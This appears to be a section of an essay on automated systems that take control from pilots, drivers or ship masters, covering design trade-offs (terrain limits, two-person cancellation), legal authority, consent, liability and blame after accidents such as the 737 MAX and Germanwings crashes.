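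Others disagreed about how much automation had already helped. The Russian military pilot Alexander Sinyugin told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that automation had saved the flydubai passengers, and that reports exaggerated the role of a plumber who helped to overpower the co-pilot. Yet a 737 has no hard limits like those of an Airbus, so a pilot who pushes the nose down mostly gets warnings and resistance. Captain C.S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, said the aircraft would have crashed without the third pilot who landed it (IANS's *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026)). Andrei Patrakov, founder of the flight safety service RunAvia, said in Соколова (2026), *Автопилот не заменит экипаж, эксперт разобрал инцидент с рейсом Flydubai*, that an autopilot cannot fully replace two pilots who are unable to fly.

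Randhawa and Patrakov are right about the aircraft as it was, but their objections are weaker against a future system, because Garmin's Autoland can already land smaller aircraft without a pilot.

### Designs between cancelling and lockout

A designer can also make cancelling harder but still possible, for example by requiring two people to cancel together, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both. On both MAX flights two pilots were in the cockpit, so this would have taken them only a few seconds, provided they knew what to cancel. On the Germanwings flight the co-pilot was alone and could not have cancelled a takeover. The rule also suits flydubai 1073, where two healthy pilots took over from a single attacker.

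Requiring two people to consent to a cancellation fails when only one healthy pilot is left. On the Lufthansa flight to Seville, the captain returned to find his co-pilot ill. If a machine had taken over by then, the captain could not have cancelled the takeover alone, even if the machine was making a mistake. A controller on the ground could give the second consent. This is safer than letting the controller fly the aircraft, because an attacker who imitated the controller could only help to return control to the cockpit. But the captain would then need a working radio link to override a faulty machine.

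Another option is to let one pilot cancel after a delay. That would work in a case like flydubai 1073, where help arrived within minutes. On the Germanwings flight, a delay would only have postponed the crash, unless the captain used the time to break through the door. A delay is also dangerous if the machine is wrong. Ethiopian 302 was in the air for only six minutes, and making its crew wait one minute could have removed any chance of recovery.

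Designers can also restrict what the machine may do. Soon after the 2001 attacks, the Berkeley engineer Edward Lee proposed "Soft Walls", a system that would store a map of forbidden airspace on board and push the aircraft away as it approached the edge. The pilot would fly normally everywhere else. Nobody on the ground could command the aircraft. Some pilots worried about emergencies, and Lee replied that no emergency would justify trying to land in the middle of a city.

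A limit that blocked only paths into terrain would work much the same way. It would have stopped the Germanwings descent but left the FedEx crew free to maneuver violently, as long as they had enough height. Most importantly, it would never need to push the nose down, so a fault like the one on the MAX would cause an unnecessary climb or turn. That could still stall the aircraft or bring it close to another, but the crew would usually have more time to respond than they had with MCAS.

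Such a limit would not have saved the MAX aircraft from MCAS. Like the pilots, it would have used the elevators to raise the nose, and the elevators could not overcome the more powerful stabiliser, which MCAS was using to lower it.

| Who can cancel, or what the machine may do | Faulty machine, as on the 737 MAX | Hostile pilot, as on Germanwings 9525 |
|---|---|---|
| Either pilot cancels at once | Crew can recover if they understand the fault in time | Co-pilot cancels and continues |
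| Nobody aboard cancels | A lasting fault is fatal | Co-pilot loses control, but the aircraft must land itself |
| Two people cancel together | Crew can recover slightly later | Co-pilot cannot cancel alone |
| One pilot cancels after a delay | Delay may use up the remaining height | Crash comes later unless help arrives |
| Machine only blocks paths into terrain | A fault causes an unneeded climb or turn | Descent into the mountain fails |

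The most promising combination is a terrain limit that two people can cancel together. Its errors are less dangerous than a dive, a full crew can correct them, and a pilot alone cannot switch it off. It leaves the rest of the aircraft under the pilot's control, so it does not need to be able to land. The reliability calculation still applies, but fewer of its errors would be fatal.

A pilot who could not fly into a mountain could still destroy the aircraft in other ways. The simplest is to shut off the fuel to both engines, after which no automatic limit can keep the aircraft in the air for long. A machine could also block the fuel switches, but crews need them when an engine catches fire.

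## Who may authorise a takeover and who answers for it

A terrain limit that a pilot could not switch off alone would reduce the captain's authority, so someone else would have to approve it before the flight. Whoever approves the machine also becomes partly answerable for what it does. The law gives limited guidance on this, because most rules about who commands a vehicle deal with disputes between people.

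### Final authority in law

American law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flying rules as far as the emergency requires. The regulation does not mention machines, so it neither forbids nor permits a takeover. It establishes who has final authority when people disagree. Regulators have never read it as requiring an aircraft to obey every command, since they certified Airbus's hard limits. The legal obstacle to a lockout is a separate certification standard, which requires that each pilot have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot.

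The regulation also leaves nobody aboard who can exercise final authority between a lone pilot's collapse and the landing. AOPA, the American pilots' association, quotes the federal definition of the pilot in command as a person designated before or during the flight. A second pilot can take that role, but Autoland cannot, and a passenger does not become a pilot by pressing its button. Autoland can break a rule in an emergency only if its designers foresaw the need.

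The law of the sea comes closest to prohibiting a takeover. *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), part of the main treaty on safety at sea, bars the owner and "any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master considers necessary for safe navigation. A machine is not a person, but the rule still covers the owner who installs it, so if the machine blocked a turn, the master could argue that the owner had restricted his decision. However, the treaty protects only decisions that the master makes for safety or the environment, so it would not help a master who was asleep or who steered towards rocks on purpose.

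The master's discretion also has exceptions. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997) put that discretion into Britain's national law but left the powers of pilots and harbour masters intact. Lawmakers could presumably make a similar exception for a machine.

These rules do not bind warships. *The Commanding Officer* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a US Navy commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" unless a competent authority lifts it. Under the Navy's own regulations, in a chapter also called *The Commanding Officer*, a captain who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. The Navy could therefore order its ships to carry a takeover system, but the captain would still answer for what it did. Holding the captain responsible would be hard to defend if the captain could not switch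 the system off, because the same regulations require a captain's authority to match the responsibility.

Road law permits takeovers most clearly. An amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since 2016, treats systems that influence the driving as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The treaty would therefore allow a car to lock out its driver if a UN regulation approved the design. The current steering regulations do not allow this, because they require that the driver be able to override the system. Since 2022 the convention has also let countries accept an approved automated driving system in place of a driver.

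Train drivers have never had a comparable claim to final authority, since they must obey signals and dispatchers. That may be one reason Congress could require automatic braking without much argument about the driver's rights.

### Where the authorisation comes from

At the forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described two arrangements. The machine either proposes a decision and waits for the operator's approval, or starts to act while the operator can still override it. A takeover cannot wait for approval, and a lockout also removes the chance to override, so more depends on the permission somebody gave earlier.

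| Source of permission | Who consents | Who can revoke it | Who can inspect the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's mandate | Elected representatives, on everyone's behalf | The legislature | Anyone can read the law, but the technical details are harder to obtain |
| Regulator's certification | The regulator, on behalf of passengers and crew | The regulator, for instance by grounding the aircraft | The regulator, if the manufacturer is honest |
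| Owner's choice | The airline, railway or car buyer | The owner, unless the law requires the system | The owner, as far as the manufacturer allows |
| Operator's advance consent | The pilot or driver | The operator, unless the consent is binding | The operator, if the manual is complete |
| Passenger's button | One passenger, for everyone aboard | The operator, if able to cancel | Passengers see little beyond the instructions |
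| Remote official | The official, using powers from the state | The official or a superior | The official's employer, and courts afterwards |

A passenger can start a takeover by pressing a button, and an official can start one remotely, but somebody must first have given them that power, as Japanese law does for bus passengers. AP's *After Alps crash, some experts ponder flights without pilots* (2015) reports the idea of letting officials on the ground take control from a rogue pilot. A state that wanted to do this would have to decide which official had the power and whether it extended to foreign aircraft.

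A legislature has the best claim to represent the public, but its mandates are slow to change. If a fault appeared in a takeover system, a regulator could ground the aircraft within days, while a legislature might need months to amend the law. It therefore makes sense for a legislature to require protection and let a regulator set the technical conditions.

Certification has a different weakness, which the Boeing 737 MAX exposed. Pilots could not have agreed to MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it, and the FAA certified the aircraft without fully understanding the system. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* treats the MAX as a failure of governance as well as engineering. Such a failure would be worse for a lockout. Outside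 experts would need access to the conditions for a takeover and the test results. Publishing everything would help a hostile pilot, but independent reviewers could see the sensitive details in confidence.

### What passengers and pilots can claim

Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Autopilot*, written after the Germanwings crash, argues on passengers' behalf that a pilot who has headed the aircraft for the ground should be overridden. It also accepts that people might prefer the risk of human error to the risk of a computer failing in a complex situation.

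That preference is reasonable if people expect a human to handle surprises better. It is harder to defend if they simply prefer human error to machine error, because the passengers die either way. Passengers gave the captain authority over their lives so that they would arrive safely, and a captain who uses it to kill them has no claim to keep it. The best argument for a pilot's professional judgement also concerns passengers, since a good pilot protects them from a faulty machine. The pilot's personal freedom matters little on an airliner. It matters more for someone flying alone over empty country, though even there a crash can hurt people on the ground.

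*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that overriding people need not deny their autonomy, drawing on Kant's idea that acting means acting for reasons. If you are about to walk in front of a car and do not hear a shouted warning, somebody can pull you back without violating your autonomy, because you never decided to be run over. The same argument covers the Philadelphia train driver. He was trying to reach New York, so automatic braking would have served his own purpose.

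A hostile pilot has made a decision, so the argument needs another step. According to the paper, an act with no coherent rationale is not an exercise of autonomy, so others may prevent it if they use no more force than necessary. Many people would reach the same conclusion more directly, because the passengers have a right not to be killed whether or not the pilot's reasons are coherent. The limit on force is still useful because it favours blocking a descent into terrain over taking away every control for the rest of the flight.

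The philosopher Patrick Lin thinks such a limited response would fail. In Gizmodo's *A.I. Pilots Are Not the Solution to Preventing Airline Crashes*, he argues that a machine could prevent another Germanwings crash only by controlling the whole flight, including taxiing, and locking every human out of the cockpit. He is right that a hostile pilot would use any override within reach, though the Germanwings co-pilot could not have cancelled a terrain limit alone if doing so required two people. Lin's argument is stronger in the case of a pilot who would cut off the fuel instead of flying into terrain.

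AVweb's *The Uncrashable Airplane Is Within Reach* argues for giving the aircraft the "last say" and blames policy and public fear for the delay in doing so. The 737 MAX crashes later gave people good reason for that fear, although MCAS did not formally have the last say.

### Consent in advance

A pilot could agree, while healthy, that a machine may take control during a seizure or a psychotic episode. If the pilot then tried to cancel, the machine would keep control, following the pilot's earlier decision. Odysseus makes a similar arrangement in the *Odyssey* so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release.

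The comparison with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, works best for illness, because someone who fears losing their judgement has a good reason to want protection from their later self. But Odysseus knew what his crew would do and why, whereas a pilot who agreed to be locked out of the controls would also be accepting the machine's unknown errors. The pilot might resist because the machine had misread a sensor, and the agreement was meant to restrain only an impaired pilot. It would therefore have to state what evidence triggered a takeover and what the machine could then do.

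Consent is also less free if a pilot must give it to keep a job. Airlines already require medical checks on the same terms, and few people think this is wrong, because the checks are meant to protect others. This suggests that something other than the pilot's consent justifies a lockout on an airliner. The consent is more useful as evidence that the pilot understands the system. F-16 pilots consent more meaningfully to Auto-GCAS, because they can turn it off and mostly leave it on.

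*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says that people whose autonomy a system puts at risk should have the information and opportunity to agree to its use or opt out, and that somebody should be able to intervene if it goes wrong. Where manual override is impossible, it calls for automatic controls that stop the system safely. A train can meet that last condition by braking, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its machine would have to keep flying safely after the fault that made people want to intervene.

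Airline passengers can opt out only by not flying, and they cannot judge false-takeover rates when they buy a ticket. Their consent is therefore too weak to authorise a lockout. A public decision with open hearings would be a better basis for authorising one, although it would still expose some people to a risk they had opposed.

### Machines that apply rules and machines that judge

People chose the speed limits and safety margins that positive train control enforces, so we can ask them to defend their choices. Lin told the National Academy of Engineering forum that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", and that law and ethics treat these differently from decisions made in the moment. Engineers have months to choose a threshold, so we may forgive them less readily than we would a guard who freezes in an emergency.

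Some researchers want the machine to do more of the moral reasoning. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose software that would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. In one of their two simulations, a theorem prover took less than a second to establish that the software must lock an attacker's gun. In the other, it took three seconds to establish that police could fire at the attacker to save lives.

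The second proof uses the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action that does both good and harm if the action isn't forbidden in itself and does enough net good. The person acting must also intend only the good, not use the harm as a means to it, and have no way to avoid the action. A takeover system can meet most of these conditions, since it doesn't save people by means of the deaths that false takeovers cause. The last condition is harder to meet on an airliner, where a healthy second pilot may be a safer remedy.

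The proofs depend on facts that a real machine would struggle to establish. Bringsjord and colleagues require the software to be able to know what the person intends, but the Germanwings co-pilot concealed his intentions. An aircraft also still has to land after its controls are locked, whereas a locked gun is harmless. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues thought similar software could already shut down a drunk driver's car, but NHTSA was still looking for suitable technology five years later.

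They also want the machine to act ethically where local law departs from standard Western ethical theories. They would build its rules into hardware so that hackers could not remove them. This might stop a hostile pilot from disabling the rules, but would also make them hard for a regulator to change. A machine that followed its designers' ethics against the law would lack any public authorisation, even if the designers were right.

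A more modest proposal deals directly with cars. Narayanan (2019), in a paper on when a car should take control from its driver and when it should return it, objects that a machine with fixed moral rules is not really autonomous and may meet situations its programmers never considered. He proposes starting with a few general principles and letting the machine derive more detailed rules from them. His method uses fuzzy logic, in which a speed can be partly low-risk and partly high-risk at the same time.

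The car measures its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. One part of the program assesses whether taking control is right, as a matter of duty. A second assesses whether it is good, meaning that the consequences, including the effect on the driver's autonomy, justify it. A third combines the two assessments. In a simulation with 308 samples, the program found a case for takeover in 61, no case in 227 and a grey area in 20. A learning algorithm then derived rules from these results. One rule justified a takeover at about 66 mph or more if the car was also close to the edge of its lane and to the vehicle ahead.

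The learned rules reproduced all 308 of the program's classifications, but nobody checked whether those classifications were right. The part covering the driver's autonomy uses the same three measurements as the part covering duty, so it cannot distinguish a driver who has fainted from one who is overtaking.

The principles also do not cover an obvious danger, because they support a takeover only when speed, lane position and distance all indicate high risk. If a sleeping driver stays in the middle of the lane while approaching a stationary lorry at 75 mph, the lane position counts as safe, so neither principle applies and the program returns its neutral value. The rules for handing back control have a similar gap, since they let the car return control once the traffic risk has fallen, even if the driver is still unconscious.

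Narayanan hopes that machines will avoid human prejudice by deriving their own rules, but a designer chose the measurements and the speeds that count as risky, and those choices determine most of the result. He also suggests that a machine could experiment with the risk settings. A takeover system that did this could use conditions that nobody had approved, which would undermine its authorisation. A learning system could still suggest better conditions, provided a regulator approved each change before it took effect.

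More sophisticated reasoning does not make the machine answerable either. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that people can judge a machine's action by ethical standards without implying that the machine deliberated ethically. It would leave moral and legal responsibility with the people and organisations that develop and use the machine. That seems right for takeovers, since a court cannot usefully punish an autopilot, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility among those developers and users.

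### Trials and discipline after the accidents

The Philadelphia district attorney decided in 2017 not to prosecute the Amtrak driver. A victim's family filed a private complaint, a judge ordered charges, and the state attorney general took over the case. Judges twice dismissed the charges and other courts restored them. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the driver of all charges, including eight counts of involuntary manslaughter. Amtrak agreed to pay up to $265 million to the victims, but no Amtrak manager stood trial over the missing signal change.

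In July 2024 a Spanish court convicted the Santiago driver and Andrés Cortabitarte, a former safety director at Adif, the organisation responsible for the line. It sentenced each to two and a half years for homicide through serious professional negligence. An appeal court later acquitted Cortabitarte, the only person convicted who had been responsible for the line rather than the train. His acquittal was the subject of Bustos's 2026 article.

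After the McCain collision, the Navy mainly held those in charge responsible. In May 2018 the captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial. He received a reprimand, gave up $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors to steer also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. The Navy had dismissed the admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet two days after the collision, which followed several other accidents. The Navy's response reached higher in the organisation than the response in either railway case, but it did not extend to the people who designed the ship's consoles.

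The differences partly reflect the law. A navy can remove an admiral it has lost confidence in, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof of an individual's guilt. A death is easier to connect to a driver who did not brake than to a planner who left a curve unprotected years earlier. The planner may have done more to cause the accident, but many other people probably approved the plan.

When a hostile pilot dies in the crash, there may be nobody left to prosecute. German prosecutors closed their Germanwings investigation in 2017 without charging anyone. In 2021 a court in Hamm rejected relatives' claims for further compensation from Lufthansa because it considered the pilot's medical checks the state's responsibility.

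### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system that fails to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. But newspapers blamed "human error", and even the presidential commission, which criticised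 the plant's management, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

Elish argues that an account ending with the operators' mistakes, which she does not deny, leaves out the people who built the control room and ran the plant. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Elish and Hwang had already found the same emphasis on human responsibility in the history of autopilots, even as machines did more of the flying. *An Ethical Inquiry of the Effect of Cockpit Automation on the Responsibilities* (2020) similarly argues that airline pilots keep ultimate responsibility although automation has taken much of their real authority.

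The MAX crews fit the idea well, because they had to correct a system they had not known about or could no longer overcome. The McCain's helmsman also fits well, because his wheel no longer worked and his display did not make the reason obvious. The Santiago driver fits only partly. He controlled the train and took a badly timed call, but the line's planners had explicitly "exported" the risk to him. The Philadelphia driver fits even less, because no automation misled him. The railway failed by giving him no protection.

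A cancel button could create a new moral crumple zone. After a false takeover, the manufacturer could argue that the pilot should have cancelled, even if the pilot had only seconds to understand what was happening. A pilot who cancelled a correct takeover would be blamed even more. Ito called overriding a machine and then being wrong "a huge risk". It would be fairer to hold operators responsible for not cancelling only when tests with ordinary crews show that most would have recognised the fault in time.

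### Experiments on shared blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people blame humans more than machines for the same mistake. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, and a secondary driver monitored it and could override the primary driver. Each driver could be a person or a machine.

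In one version, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. This is a false takeover when the secondary driver is a machine. In another, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, which corresponds to a missed takeover. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. For machines, the researchers combined the ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

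The first study compared four pairings of people and machines. The second compared the mixed pairings with an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one. The third made the drivers choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The main analyses covered 786, 382 and 586 people.

After a false takeover, people blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, they gave that driver a blame score about 63 points higher on a 100-point scale than the driver who had done nothing wrong, and it made no significant difference whether the mistaken driver was a human or a machine. When a takeover was missed, both drivers had made a mistake, but people blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

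Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared the blame. In the second study, a fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian scored 76 for blame, while a machine that failed to correct a human driver scored 49. Higher expectations of humans did not explain why the human drivers scored higher, since participants rated humans and machines as about equally competent. In the third study, which involved a choice between victims, the difference between humans and machines disappeared.

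The journal version, published in 2020, reported the same main result. But participants were judging short stories, while jurors hear days of evidence and argument. The human driver in the stories was also awake and made a mistake. People might be much harsher on a machine that failed to help an unconscious driver, which is the situation most takeover systems are designed for.

Awad and colleagues cite the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, as support for their findings. Reports after the crash spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film. But the NTSB later criticised Tesla's design as well as the driver, so a thorough investigation can correct the first impression. More recently, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for another fatal crash, in which the driver had been looking for a dropped phone. Godwin's *Non Compos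 Machinae* counts the verdict among the first of its kind. The jury assigned the driver two thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one third, which fits the experiments, but it also ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

### Paying for false and missed takeovers

If a passenger is killed on an international flight, the Montreal Convention requires the airline to compensate the family for proven losses up to roughly $200,000, whoever made the mistake. The airline must also pay for losses above that limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. It can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

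After a false takeover, the manufacturer is the obvious party to sue, because the operator was doing nothing wrong and the machine's action is on record. The owner may share the liability if it skipped maintenance or ignored a known fault. The regulator that certified the machine will seldom pay damages, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people could not sue the government over how the FAA had checked aircraft designs.

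A manufacturer has a better defence for a missed takeover than for a false one, because the operator had already failed. If the vehicle had no takeover system, the victims would have to show that a sensible company would have installed one, or that the law required it. A company that installs a system also takes on liability for false takeovers.

This imbalance could make machines intervene too rarely. Suppose a missed takeover does 999 times as much harm as a false one. Harm is then lowest if the machine takes over whenever the probability that the operator has failed exceeds 0.1%. But if the manufacturer expects to pay for all the harm from false takeovers and only a third of the harm from missed ones, as in the Florida jury's division of responsibility, its costs are lowest at a threshold of about 0.3%. The higher threshold would leave more failed operators in control.

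Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that national safety rules may be necessary, because juries might be too lenient on machines that share control with people. A regulator could limit both missed and false takeovers, so that a manufacturer could not reduce one by allowing more of the other. It could also require a recorder to store what the machine detected, when it took control and whether anyone tried to cancel it.
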